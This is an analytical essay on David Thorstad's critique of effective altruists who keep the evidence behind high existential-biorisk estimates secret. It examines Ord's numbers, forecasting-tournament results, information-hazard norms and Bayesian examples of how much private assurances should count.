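# David Thorstad's critique of withheld evidence in effective altruist estimates of biological risk

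## The biorisk estimates and the information withheld behind them

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and a former postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research center connected to the effective altruism movement. He is one of the movement's leading critics, and he said in *#18 David Thorstad*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that he has never been a member.

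In 2023 Thorstad began a series of posts about biological risk on his blog, Reflective Altruism. He argued that prominent effective altruists overestimate the chance that a pandemic will end humanity's future. He also reported that when he asked what exactly the threat was, some of them declined to tell him, saying the details were too dangerous to spread. The dispute is therefore about both the size of the probability and how outsiders should treat an estimate when the reasons for it are kept private.

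Effective altruists use evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Early on, they mostly backed charities that prevent malaria or encourage childhood vaccination. Many later turned to risks that could end human history. Open Philanthropy, the movement's major funder, increased its grants for global catastrophic risks by 700% between 2019 and 2022, as Pierson and Gibert recount.

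The reasoning behind that turn goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the step from 99% to 100% dead was a much greater loss than the step from peace to 99%, because only extinction also removes every later generation. Most people think the first step is the greater loss. In 2021 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill quantified the idea, arguing that cutting the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would save more lives in expectation than the best near-term charities. If the future would otherwise hold a trillion people, that reduction would save 10,000 lives in expectation. People who give the far future this weight call themselves longtermists, and they often have far larger futures in mind.

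The biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie have used the same argument. They grant that the probability of extinction from bioweapons may be low, but say that reducing it could still be very valuable because all future generations are at stake. Thorstad quotes their abstract in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 2)*.

On this way of counting, even a small probability has to be roughly right, because a program that removes a tenth of the extinction risk is worth a hundred times as much if the risk is 1% as if it is 0.01%. Thorstad accepts that preventing pandemics is worthwhile, but he told Pierson and Gibert that preventing malaria might do more good if the existential part of the risk is smaller.

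### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. Existential biorisk is the probability of such a catastrophe from biological causes, usually for the period to 2100. Global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is broader and covers any biological disaster of global scale, whether or not it threatens human survival. The 1918 influenza, for example, was a global catastrophe but did not come close to ending civilization. A threat model describes who could cause a harm, by what steps and with what means.

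*What are information hazards?*, an explainer from Convergence Analysis, a group that works on existential risk, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2011 definition of an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Bostrom distinguished several kinds. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, since knowing that something is possible can be enough to prompt a capable person to pursue it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a danger, even one already in the open literature, because doing so shortens an attacker's long search through possible methods.

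The attention hazard is the most relevant to Thorstad's experience. If it is real, a researcher has a reason not to reveal even which published finding worries them, so a critic cannot get an answer by offering to discuss only public information. But calling information hazardous does not settle whether to withhold it. Convergence Analysis stresses that a hazard is a risk of harm, not a certainty, and that some hazardous information is still worth sharing because the benefits are larger.

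### The published numbers

The best-known high estimate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10,000 from natural ones. Both figures include permanent collapse as well as extinction, and Ord thinks collapse accounts for most of the natural risk. He intends his numbers to show the right order of magnitude and warns against reading them as precise.

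Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, finds too little argument behind either number. He also says that many leading effective altruists put the chance of existential catastrophe from biological causes by 2100 at between 1.0% and 3.3%, where the upper figure is Ord's 1 in 30. That range does not cover everyone in or near the movement, since Thorstad notes that many of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates are orders of magnitude lower.

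In 2023, 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, also put the risk well below Thorstad's range. A reader's comment on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post by a researcher in the field, quoted the organization's view at the time that the risk of existential biological catastrophe was around 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest figure in Thorstad's range, and very likely above 0.01%. The organization admitted that its staff had not thought about this in detail. Its current profile, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, reports that some researchers put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe within 100 years above 1 in 10,000 and potentially as high as 1 in 100. This range covers only extinction, whereas the earlier figure was the organization's own judgment about existential catastrophe. As evidence for the newer range, 80,000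 Hours relies on a forecasting tournament, which it calls perhaps the best source available.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that event, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a strong record in short-run forecasting contests. Fourteen of the experts counted as biorisk experts, and eight of those were graduate students. The institute defined extinction as a fall in world population below 5,000, and catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

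In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams reports that the final median estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 1% among biorisk experts. During the tournament, the superforecasters' median fell by a factor of ten, reportedly from 0.1%, and the experts' rose slightly, reportedly from 0.7%. The two groups finished further apart than they began, after four months in which the organizers paid participants to persuade one another. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, likewise found that neither side materially changed the other's views across the tournament as a whole.

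Williams also collects older figures. A 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2.05%. In 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a population loss above 95% at 0.17%.

| Source | Date | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | 2.05% | Extinction by 2100, all biological causes |
| Ord, engineered pandemics | 2020 | 3.3% (1 in 30) | Existential catastrophe within about a century |
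| Ord, natural pandemics | 2020 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | Existential catastrophe within about a century |
| Metaculus | 2021 | 0.17% | Loss of over 95% of the population by 2100 |
| Tournament biorisk experts | 2022 | 1% | Extinction by 2100, engineered pathogens |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | Extinction by 2100, engineered pathogens |
| Leading effective altruists, according to Thorstad | 2023 | 1.0–3.3% | Existential catastrophe by 2100, all biological causes |
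| 80,000 Hours, earlier profile | quoted in 2023 | around 0.1% | Existential biological catastrophe |
| 80,000 Hours, current profile | 2026 | 0.01–1% | Extinction within 100 years, all biological causes |

Some of the spread comes from differing definitions. Ord's figure includes a collapse without recovery and the tournament's does not, so the threefold gap between Ord and the biorisk experts may not reflect any disagreement. The experts and the superforecasters answered the same question, so the hundredfold gap between them is a real disagreement.

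The tournament also asked about less severe outcomes. Experts gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, and superforecasters gave 4%. For an engineered catastrophe, with at least 10% dead, the medians were 3% and 0.8%. The groups differ by a factor of about three or four on these questions, but by a factor of a hundred on extinction. Dividing one median by another is crude, but the answers imply that about one engineered catastrophe in three would end in extinction according to the experts, and about one in eighty according to the superforecasters. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether such a catastrophe would leave no survivors, which is also where an undisclosed threat model could make the most difference.

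The comparison draws on few biorisk experts, and only seven of the fourteen completed the final survey, although Williams reports that the shifts in opinion persist among people who answered both times. The institute recruited partly through the Effective Altruism Forum and organizations that work on existential risk, and its team expects these experts to worry more about extreme outcomes than attendees of an ordinary health security conference would. In a passage of the full report that a reader quotes beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. The 42% covers all the tournament's experts, with no separate figure for the biorisk group, but it still makes the experts a poor independent check on what effective altruists believe.

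The two groups' forecasting records don't show which is more likely to be right, either. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. Those questions covered about three years, and nobody knows how well accuracy over three years predicts accuracy on forecasts to 2100.

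People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the institute surveyed members of the public, those who answered in odds gave extinction risks six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in percentages. One of its employees, replying to readers of the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, expected a weaker effect among tournament participants, who were more used to such questions. Even a much weaker effect could be as large as the two orders of magnitude between 1% and 0.01%.

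The experts' median forecast for bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, whether by states or by anyone else, while the superforecasters' medians were slightly above zero. Yet the experts gave a higher chance of extinction by 2100. They may think nearly all the danger comes after 2050. Williams suggests two other explanations. Forecasters may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular pathways, or the experts may have had in mind pathways the questions didn't cover, such as a release by an AI system. It is impossible to tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right, and the experts' reasons are not on record.

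### Where the secrecy enters

The institute worried that written arguments about extinction from pathogens might create information hazards, so it moved those questions out of the main tournament and into surveys that asked only for a number. The medians of 1% and 0.01%, on which 80,000 Hours now relies, therefore come without any published argument. This differs from withholding evidence because the organizers never collected the arguments, and Williams does not suggest that either group relied on secret knowledge.

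The other published estimates do not rely on secret information either. Ord argues from the public record of past pandemics, laboratory accidents, state weapons programs and the spread of biotechnology. 80,000 Hours warns people entering the field about information hazards but bases its range on the tournament.

The nearest thing to an open appeal to withheld evidence comes from the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, a member of that team argues against preparing for biological threats one pathogen at a time, because assumptions about which ones are dangerous keep failing, and mentions many examples "that I won't describe publicly". These examples support a claim about strategy. The writer gives no overall probability of catastrophe, but estimates that technology accounts for more than 99% of the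 biological risk that could threaten extinction, and that natural disease has less than a 1 in 1 million chance of causing extinction. The writer has also come to think that biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that most of the existential risk comes through indirect routes, such as a collapse from which industrial civilization cannot recover. This view is in tension with the tournament experts' forecasts, which imply a one-in-three chance that a biological catastrophe leads to extinction.

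Effective altruists have written openly about their field's general habit of secrecy. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complain in *Bioinfohazards* that calling out "Info hazard!" ends discussion of what form a biological threat could take. A mentor quoted in *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* says that advocates of biosecurity policies "cannot fully disclose their reasoning", and a local organizer replying to the post writes that neither they nor their group's members have access to the threat models that specialists actually worry about. These statements describe general practice, and none ties a particular probability to a particular piece of hidden evidence. The refusal to explain a high estimate because the information was hazardous happened in private conversations with Thorstad, and the public record of those conversations is his own account.

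## Thorstad's argument that withheld evidence cannot support a high estimate

Thorstad describes these conversations in one paragraph at the opening of Part 9 of *Exaggerating the risks*, published on 8 July 2023. He wrote that he had found the biorisk posts hard to write because he could not get people to tell him exactly what the risk was supposed to be. When he asked high-ranking effective altruists, including some who worked in biosecurity, they told him the details were an information hazard. He proposed that an outside body, such as a major government health agency or the CIA, check the claim instead, and they refused that too. One of them said they understood why he could not believe them without detailed arguments for their views, and that they "could make do with that result".

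The last remark makes some sense, because someone who has seen the evidence can act on it without a critic's agreement. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, likewise sets out a worldview "rather than trying to persuade a skeptical audience", although it gives some of its reasoning.

Most of the series is about published arguments, and very little is about secrecy. But Thorstad explains in Part 13 that because nobody would describe the threat to him directly, he started with the reasons experts and policymakers have for doubting it, and only then examined the arguments in its favor.

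### The steps of the argument

Thorstad never sets out the argument from secrecy in full. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. A 1-in-30 chance of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 is an extraordinary claim, so it starts out improbable. (Thorstad's own premise.)
2. Only extraordinary evidence can make an extraordinary claim probable. (Thorstad's own premise.)
3. Evidence should move an outsider far only if that outsider, or some independent body, can assess it. (Reconstruction.)
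4. The insiders will not let anyone independent assess what they are withholding. (Thorstad's report of his conversations.)
5. The published evidence falls well short of extraordinary. (Thorstad's own premise, which he defends in Parts 12 and 13.)
6. Outsiders should therefore not accept the high estimate. (Reconstruction.)

The conclusion is only about what outsiders should believe. The insiders could still be right, and their beliefs could still be reasonable.

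Thorstad defends the second premise in a separate post, *Epistemics (Part 6: Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence)* (2023), where he writes that "anything less than extraordinary evidence cannot lend significant probability to extraordinary claims". His two main examples come from outside biology. The economist Robin Hanson gave substantial weight to the idea that some UFO sightings involve real devices belonging to secret groups, on Earth or beyond it, and dismissed observer error in a few lines. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, relying largely on economics blogs, was confident that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Both men had published their reasons, which Thorstad found weak. He then asks whether the belief that humanity faces very high existential risk is any better supported.

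How much evidence counts as extraordinary depends on the starting probability. In Bayesian terms, evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 needs a ratio of about 3.4 to reach Ord's 1 in 30. Starting at 1 in 10,000 requires a ratio of about 345, and starting at 1 in 10 billion requires about 345 million.

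Thorstad does not state his prior. In Part 13 he observes that risk probabilities can be as low as 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁵⁰, and that most events pose existential risks of that size or smaller. But most events are a poor comparison for engineered pandemics over a century of advancing biotechnology. In the comments on Thorstad's post, a reader called calebp complained that the post called Ord's estimate extremely high without justifying that or offering another number. JoshuaBlake replied that Thorstad had in effect said his prior was low and Ord's evidence was too weak to move it. After rereading the post, calebp found it more reasonable and decided that a full calculation was too much to ask, but still did not see why Ord's figure was unreasonable.

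Only the third premise makes secrecy matter, and Thorstad doesn't argue for it. He seems to hold it in a mild form, since he proposed to the insiders that a qualified agency could judge the evidence without publishing it and apparently without telling him the details. His complaint is therefore better read as an objection to evidence that nobody independent has checked than as an objection to secrecy itself.

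### From grounds for doubt to Ord's estimate

Thorstad gives about a dozen reasons in Parts 9 to 11 to doubt that existential biorisk is high, and he recalls several of them in Part 13. Past pandemics killed enormous numbers of people, but the societies they struck mostly recovered. The fossil record contains only one confirmed case of disease wiping out a mammal species, a rat on remote Christmas Island. Public health measures may have cut COVID-19 cases in Wuhan and the surrounding province of Hubei by a factor of 67 by the end of February 2020, and vaccines followed during the pandemic. The Soviet Union ran the most advanced bioweapons program Thorstad knows of, but a leading weapons expert he quotes concluded that in 20 years the program never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

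Some of these reasons are more relevant to the disputed claim than others. The fossil record is strong evidence about natural disease, and Ord uses it himself. It is much weaker evidence about pathogens that people might design, which account for nearly all of Ord's estimate. Thorstad needs the evidence about how hard such weapons are to make and how well societies can respond to dispute that part of the estimate.

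In Part 12, Thorstad objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who published several rough estimates of the risk, give little credible support even for these comparatively low figures. One common method extrapolates from the death tolls of past attacks using a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but not vanishingly rare. Thorstad thinks this method faces substantial difficulties, and adds that the published power-law estimate most favorable to Ord is still orders of magnitude below 1 in 30. He also cites a thousand-page study of risky pathogen research that the US government commissioned in 2014. The largest death toll it modeled was 80 million, about 1% of the world's population, and it did not discuss existential risk.

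In Part 13, Thorstad looks through Ord's chapter for the argument behind each number. On natural pandemics, Ord reasons that humanity's long survival rules out an extinction risk above 0.1% per century, and that most of the remaining risk must come from a permanent collapse. Thorstad accepts both points but notes that they only set an upper limit on one part of the risk, which is no reason to put the total at 1 in 10,000 rather than far lower.

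Thorstad agrees with much of what Ord reports about engineered pandemics. Laboratories have leaked pathogens, biotechnology is getting cheaper and more widely available, and the treaty banning biological weapons has a tiny staff and no effective way to check compliance. But Thorstad finds no explanation of how these dangers could lead to the end of civilization. Ord suggests in one sentence that states might build, as a deterrent, a pathogen that threatens everyone. Thorstad replies that states already have a more targeted deterrent in nuclear weapons, and that Ord's claim needs a full argument.

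Ord's best example of people who wanted to destroy humanity is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked people with nerve gas in the 1990s. Thorstad disputes that this was the cult's aim. He adds that the motive is irrelevant, because Ord has to show that such a group could soon have the means to destroy humanity. At that point in the chapter, Ord asks what will happen when enough people can create a global pandemic, and Thorstad objects that this question is not an argument.

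Ord's public case establishes that accidents happen, that a few people may want mass death, and that the technology is spreading. It does not show how a terrible pandemic could become an existential catastrophe. If the insiders do have a convincing threat model, it would supply that explanation. Thorstad does not object to worrying about terrible pandemics. He told Pierson and Gibert that effective altruists were among the few groups warning about them before COVID-19.

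### Objections to Part 13

Thorstad relies heavily on expert opinion. He says that most experts are deeply skeptical of Ord's claim, and concludes that Ord owes especially detailed and strong arguments. In the comments on Thorstad's post, a reader called ClimateDoc looked in Part 10 for these experts and found two papers by a total of seven authors, plus a panel of four experts convened by one of the seven. Another reader, JWS, listed the same sources and asked what share of the field they represented.

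Thorstad replied that he considered the claim uncontroversial. He asked another commenter, Peeter Laas, to say so publicly. Laas has a doctorate in gene technology and 13 years on a European government's biotechnology advisory board, and had written that he could not see the risk getting anywhere near 1% by 2100 unless the relevant laboratories and pathogens spread unnecessarily. His comment adds one informed skeptic but doesn't establish what most experts think. JWS replied that Thorstad still owed evidence for the claim, and ClimateDoc asked again what it was based on. Thorstad did not answer either of them in the thread.

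The papers also don't fully match the claim. In one of them, Catherine Jefferson and colleagues conclude that a bioterrorist attack would most likely be crude and kill far fewer people than popular scenarios suggest, though they allow that speculative thinking about the future has a place. Existential risk estimates concern the worst attack, and a judgment about the most likely attack is weak evidence about that.

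JWS's second complaint was that Thorstad, in Part 11, reported that the superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament had lowered their median estimate of extinction risk, but left out that the biorisk experts had raised theirs to 1%. The omission is a real fault in a series that leans on expert opinion. Thorstad could fairly have discounted the experts' figure, since the tournament recruited heavily from effective altruist circles, as the cross-poster Vasco Grilo pointed out in the same thread. But he should have reported the figure and given that reason. JWS also doubted that the gap between 1% and Ord's 3.3% showed deep skepticism, and thought that most effective altruists were not convinced of a serious risk on this scale either. The range that 80,000 Hours now gives for extinction does stop at 1%. Nobody in the exchange cited a representative survey of biologists or biosecurity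 specialists, so neither side knows what most experts think. Thorstad therefore has to justify the burden he places on Ord with his other grounds for doubt.

Steven Byrnes objected that those grounds concern the past, while Ord's estimate runs to 2100. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023. Nobody can have empirical evidence about 2085 yet, so Byrnes thought it misleading to count its absence against Ord. He raised the same objection about the Soviet program, which used the science of the 1980s. Larks added that the Soviets would presumably have kept the most dangerous parts of their program the most secret, so the public record may look reassuring because the alarming evidence was withheld.

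Grilo replied to Byrnes that vaccines and protective equipment will also improve, so the net effect of new technology is unclear. Grilo added that trends can still inform a forecast. For instance, one could check how the number of laboratory accidents has changed as DNA sequencing became cheaper, and project that forward. As Grilo remembers it, Thorstad accepts that technology may raise the risk but wants a further argument before accepting an estimate as high as Ord's.

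I think Byrnes is right that the past cannot rule out a much higher risk later in the century.

Uncertainty about the future is no more reason to estimate the risk at 1 in 30 than at 1 in 3,000, so Ord still needs a reason for choosing the higher figure.

### Whether a 1% credence is enough

In December 2025 Thorstad generalized the pattern in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*. He says that longtermists rely on several strong claims about the future, including that biological threats pose a significant near-term existential risk that people can do something about. He makes the same two charges against each. "Antecedent implausibility" means that the claim is not very plausible before one looks at the arguments for it, and "insufficient evidence" means the arguments offered so far do not change this. These charges match the first and fifth premises above, and neither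 depends on secrecy.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that a claim can matter a great deal without being probable. If someone gives 1% credence to a model on which the stakes are extremely high, the stakes are high in expectation, almost regardless of what the other 99% implies. He was defending the "time of perils" hypothesis, according to which existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. Preventing extinction this century is worth far more if humanity would then survive for a very long time. By the same reasoning, an outsider who gives the insiders' secret threat model a 1% chance of being right may already have reason to support biosecurity work, even without seeing that model.

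Thorstad calls this move a gambit because it assigns a probability without offering new evidence for it. He argues that anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since countless strong claims about the far future compete with one another, most of them must be very improbable, so a figure like 1% needs an argument. And if a case for action depends on a dozen independent claims at 1% each, their joint probability is 10⁻²⁴, which offsets much of even the largest estimates of the future population.

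Yetter Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how expected value works, and that his numbers were illustrations for readers who shared something like his priors. He did not find the Christmas carol scenario remotely as credible as the time of perils hypothesis. He also complained that the paper he was answering had called the case for that hypothesis only "inconclusive", which is no reason to treat its probability as negligible.

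Yetter Chappell is right about the arithmetic, and an inconclusive case can still justify action. The remaining disagreement is about how low the starting probability should be, which expected value theory can't settle. Secrecy makes it harder to settle, because outsiders can't compare an undescribed threat with other possibilities in the way they can compare the time of perils with a future of compulsory carols. The 1% argument gives a reason to fund biosecurity even if Ord's estimate is much too high, but it doesn't support the estimate itself.

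### What a private assurance is worth

The third premise could mean that an assurance nobody can check should not change an outsider's estimate at all (the stronger reading), or only that it should not change the estimate much (the weaker reading). An example with invented numbers shows the difference.

Suppose an outsider starts with a 1% credence that some feasible route to existential catastrophe exists, which is odds of 1 to 99. An insider says that there is one but won't describe it. Suppose insiders are four times as likely to say this if a route exists as they are if none does. The odds become 4 to 99, and the probability rises to about 3.9%. The outsider should make this update without having checked anything, so the stronger reading is wrong.

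If three insiders reached the same view independently, each assurance multiplies the odds by four, bringing them to 64 to 99, or a probability of about 39%. But if one insider found a secret argument and the other two simply accepted it, their assurances add nothing, and the probability stays at about 3.9%.

| What the outsider hears | Odds multiplied by | Chance that a route exists | Chance of catastrophe by 2100 |
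|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| One assurance | 4 | 3.9% | 0.19% |
| Three independent assurances | 64 | 39% | 2.0% |
| Three assurances, one shared argument | 4 | 3.9% | 0.19% |

The last column adds another invented number, a 5% chance that someone would use the route successfully by 2100 if it existed. A high estimate of catastrophe requires both a feasible route and its successful use. With these numbers, three independent assurances put the outsider's estimate within the 1.0–3.3% range that Thorstad attributes to leading effective altruists, but if all three rest on one argument, the estimate is well below that range.

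Real cases probably fall somewhere in between. If the second and third insiders examined the argument carefully before accepting it, their agreement is some evidence that it is sound. But outsiders can't tell whether the three worked it out separately or heard it from the same colleague. Insiders could help by explaining how they came to their view, which they can do without revealing the threat.

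The factor of four may be too high. It would be right if 80% of insiders gave the assurance when a route existed and 20% gave it when none did. But people who already fear extreme pandemics are more likely to go into biosecurity, so the second figure may be higher. If it is 40%, the factor drops to two, and a single assurance raises a probability of 1% only to about 2%. The refusal to explain adds little if the field's norms would lead people to refuse whether their argument was strong or weak. The starting probability matters even more. For someone who starts at one in a million, three independent assurances with a factor of four each raise the probability to only about 0.006%.

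Thorstad's suggestion of a health agency or the CIA looks sensible given these numbers. An agency with its own specialists and no prior commitment to the conclusion should be less likely to endorse a bad argument. If the agency were 20 times as likely to endorse the argument when a route existed as when none did, its endorsement would raise the outsider's estimate from 1% to about 17%, more than four times the estimate that a single insider's word would support.

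## Why biosecurity researchers withhold details, and the critics among them

The people who turned Thorstad away gave him no reason beyond the hazard itself, but others in the field have explained in detail why they keep threats secret. Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) do so in *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*. Chris Bakerlee was a biosecurity grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, and Tessa Alexanian works on biosecurity but does not make grants. They wrote the guidance for reading groups and people new to the field, so it is a general defense of secrecy rather than an answer to Thorstad.

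### The case for keeping quiet

In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, emailed a colleague about biological weapons. He wrote that the group had become aware of them only because "the enemy" kept expressing concern about how easy they were to make. Bakerlee and Alexanian use the email to show that a warning can give an attacker the idea. The email is good evidence of this attention hazard but weaker evidence for withholding a particular threat model, since al-Zawahiri was reacting to general public alarm. A published estimate of 1 in 30 might do some of the same harm.

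Disclosure often works in computer security because a company that learns of a flaw can usually fix it. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect many biological vulnerabilities to be vastly harder to patch, so publication may help attackers more than defenders. They allow for exceptions. In 2006 journalists ordered fragments of a viral genome, which exposed weak screening by companies that sell synthetic DNA. Bakerlee and Alexanian think publishing this probably did more good than harm. The weakness was closer to a software flaw because companies can tighten their screening.

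Bakerlee and Alexanian also tell newcomers to consult senior colleagues before doing something like publishing a blog post. If twenty-four people think of a dangerous idea and keep it to themselves, the twenty-fifth can still publish it, and nobody can take it back. Suppose each of the 25 has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the danger and publishing. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%. Even at 1% each, it is about 22%. But the same arithmetic limits secrecy, because one person's silence protects little once many others have had the idea.

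Defenders of withholding details reply that delay is valuable even if an idea comes out eventually, and that ideas can take surprisingly long to emerge. Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, though it struck Thomas Henry Huxley as obvious once he heard it.

Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that researchers often need the details to decide what to work on. Better indoor air, protective equipment and quickly adaptable vaccines would help against many threats, and both say they chose their own priorities mostly by looking at past weapons programs and published research. This is plausible as advice on choosing defenses, since a good mask protects against an airborne disease no matter who designed the disease. But Thorstad was asking how likely the disaster is, and how much to spend on masks instead of malaria nets depends on that likelihood.

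### What ten years of early publication would cost

Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the potential harm of disclosure with an example they call contrived. In it, a new weapon design accounts for 5% of catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years. If nobody publishes the design now, others will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly 10 years, leaving 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today would increase the exposure by 50%, to 30 years. Assuming that risk rises in proportion to exposure, they conclude that publication could raise the overall chance of a global catastrophe in that period by 2.5 percentage points.

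That is correct only if 5% is the probability that this design causes a catastrophe. Their wording makes the 5% a share of the total risk, which gives a much smaller answer. If the total risk is 3%, for example, the design contributes 5% of 3%, or 0.15%.

| Meaning of "5%" | Risk from the design over 20 years | Over 30 years | Added by early publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a catastrophe from this design | 5% | 7.5% | 2.5 points |
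| Share of a 3% total risk | 0.15% | 0.225% | 0.075 points |

The second answer is about 33 times smaller than the first. If 5% is a share of the total risk, publication adds 2.5 percentage points only when the total risk is 100%. The 3% is an illustration, although it happens to match the tournament experts' median for an engineered catastrophe by 2100, which covers a much longer period.

An extra 0.075 percentage points would still be serious. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, that increase in its probability means 600,000 more expected deaths. The correction therefore still leaves a case for caution, but the benefits of openness can more easily outweigh the harm.

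On either reading, early publication leaves the total risk unchanged if it lets defenders cut the design's yearly risk by a third, because 30 years at two-thirds of the risk equals 20 years at the full risk. This assumes that defenders would achieve nothing similar after a later disclosure. A one-third cut may be easy if a countermeasure is ready, but impossible if nobody can patch the threat. The example also treats every year as equally dangerous. If biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and more accessible, the extra decade of exposure comes when the fewest people could use the design, so early publication adds less risk than the example suggests.

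### Telling a few people

The reasons for withholding details from the public don't rule out sharing them privately. Bakerlee and Alexanian expect that it will sometimes be right to tell a few people about a risk, such as those who could develop countermeasures. Thorstad's proposal to involve a health agency or the CIA was much closer to this kind of private disclosure than to publication.

Their best reason for refusing such a proposal is that it is hard to know whom to trust. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, an Army biodefense scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. Each additional person who is told adds some risk, but intelligence agencies already hold secrets about weapons programs, so one more secret would probably add little risk.

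Bakerlee and Alexanian also suggest describing an imaginary virus only by its effects, such as how deadly and contagious it is, without speculating about its biology. That is enough for planning a response, but it would not have helped Thorstad, who doubts that anyone could produce something bad enough to end civilization.

Researchers who defend withholding details acknowledge that it has serious drawbacks. They answer the objection that their norms are awful for the field's reasoning with "Agreed, it's awful." Caution makes it harder to coordinate, to think creatively and, for newcomers, to work out what is going on. Alexanian has also said that some people she respects think the guidance encourages too much deference and secrecy, while others worry that talking so much about caution draws attention to the danger.

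### Replies to Thorstad

CEvans, the strategy director of EA Oxford, was one of two people who took up Thorstad's doubts more directly in the comments on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, the 2023 post by the researcher Nadia Montazeri. CEvans called Part 9 "somewhat disappointing epistemically" but did not rebut it. CEvans said it was easy to build an intuitive case that biological risk is not existential, and that members of the group, including biologists and engineers, often did so and moved on to other causes. CEvans added that this case was very hard to evaluate without the specialists' threat models.

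CEvans saw three options. Organizers could encourage people to defer to the field, someone could write a safe document that described credible threat models in general terms, or everyone could accept that biosecurity would probably get too little attention. CEvans preferred the document.

Alexanian replied that such a threat model would be hard to write, because one detailed enough to convince people who rank causes by existential risk might not be worth the hazard of publishing. She also conceded much of what Thorstad argues. She found it "fairly difficult" to make the case that biological threats are existential and not just catastrophic, and guessed that any existential scenario would probably involve the collapse of civilization.

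But she thought most advocacy could do without the existential claim. She wrote that effective altruists often take "not an existential risk" to mean "not very important", but hardly anyone else does. Another commenter argued similarly that natural pandemics justify most policies for responding to a biological catastrophe, and that laboratory accidents justify many policies for preventing one. Only a few proposals require discussing deliberate attacks with engineered pathogens, though defense officials may find the threat of such attacks more persuasive.

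Montazeri's post gives powered respirators as a harder case. Supplying 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 per respirator. The respirators last about five years, so maintaining the stockpile would cost around $8 billion a year before storage. She thinks advocates can justify that only by arguing that a pandemic could do irretrievable damage, an argument that requires a detailed understanding of the threat. The commenter thought the risk of accidents could probably justify even high-end equipment, but offered no figures.

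Alexanian's argument is a good one for governments, which routinely prepare for disasters far short of extinction. It is less useful to a longtermist funder, who may choose biosecurity because of the existential part of the risk. It also doesn't support Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, which nobody in the thread defended.

### What specialists have said openly

In a 2020 forum discussion of Ord's book, a commenter with a background in biosecurity offered an earlier defense of silence. The commenter warned that "tongue-biting" was common in the field, so specialists might disagree with critics without explaining why, or without saying anything. The commenter found this as frustrating as everyone else did. If specialists stay silent whatever they think, a critic cannot take their silence as either agreement or a rebuttal.

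The same commenter nevertheless reported that most people they had spoken to thought it would currently be extremely hard to cause human extinction directly with a pandemic. They expected this to become easier over the next century, and pointed out that states had built weapons meant to spread widely, whether or not that was rational.

Specialists have since said much more in public. Andrew Snyder-Beattie leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program and co-wrote the estimates that Thorstad examined in Part 12. In *The Four Pillars*, he proposes a defense strategy that includes protective equipment and measures to make indoor spaces safer. In an August 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave a 1–3% chance that a biological disaster will wipe out humanity within our lifetimes, almost the same range that Thorstad attributes to leading effective altruists. He also argued that, unlike with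 nuclear weapons, defenders could do a lot at surprisingly low cost.

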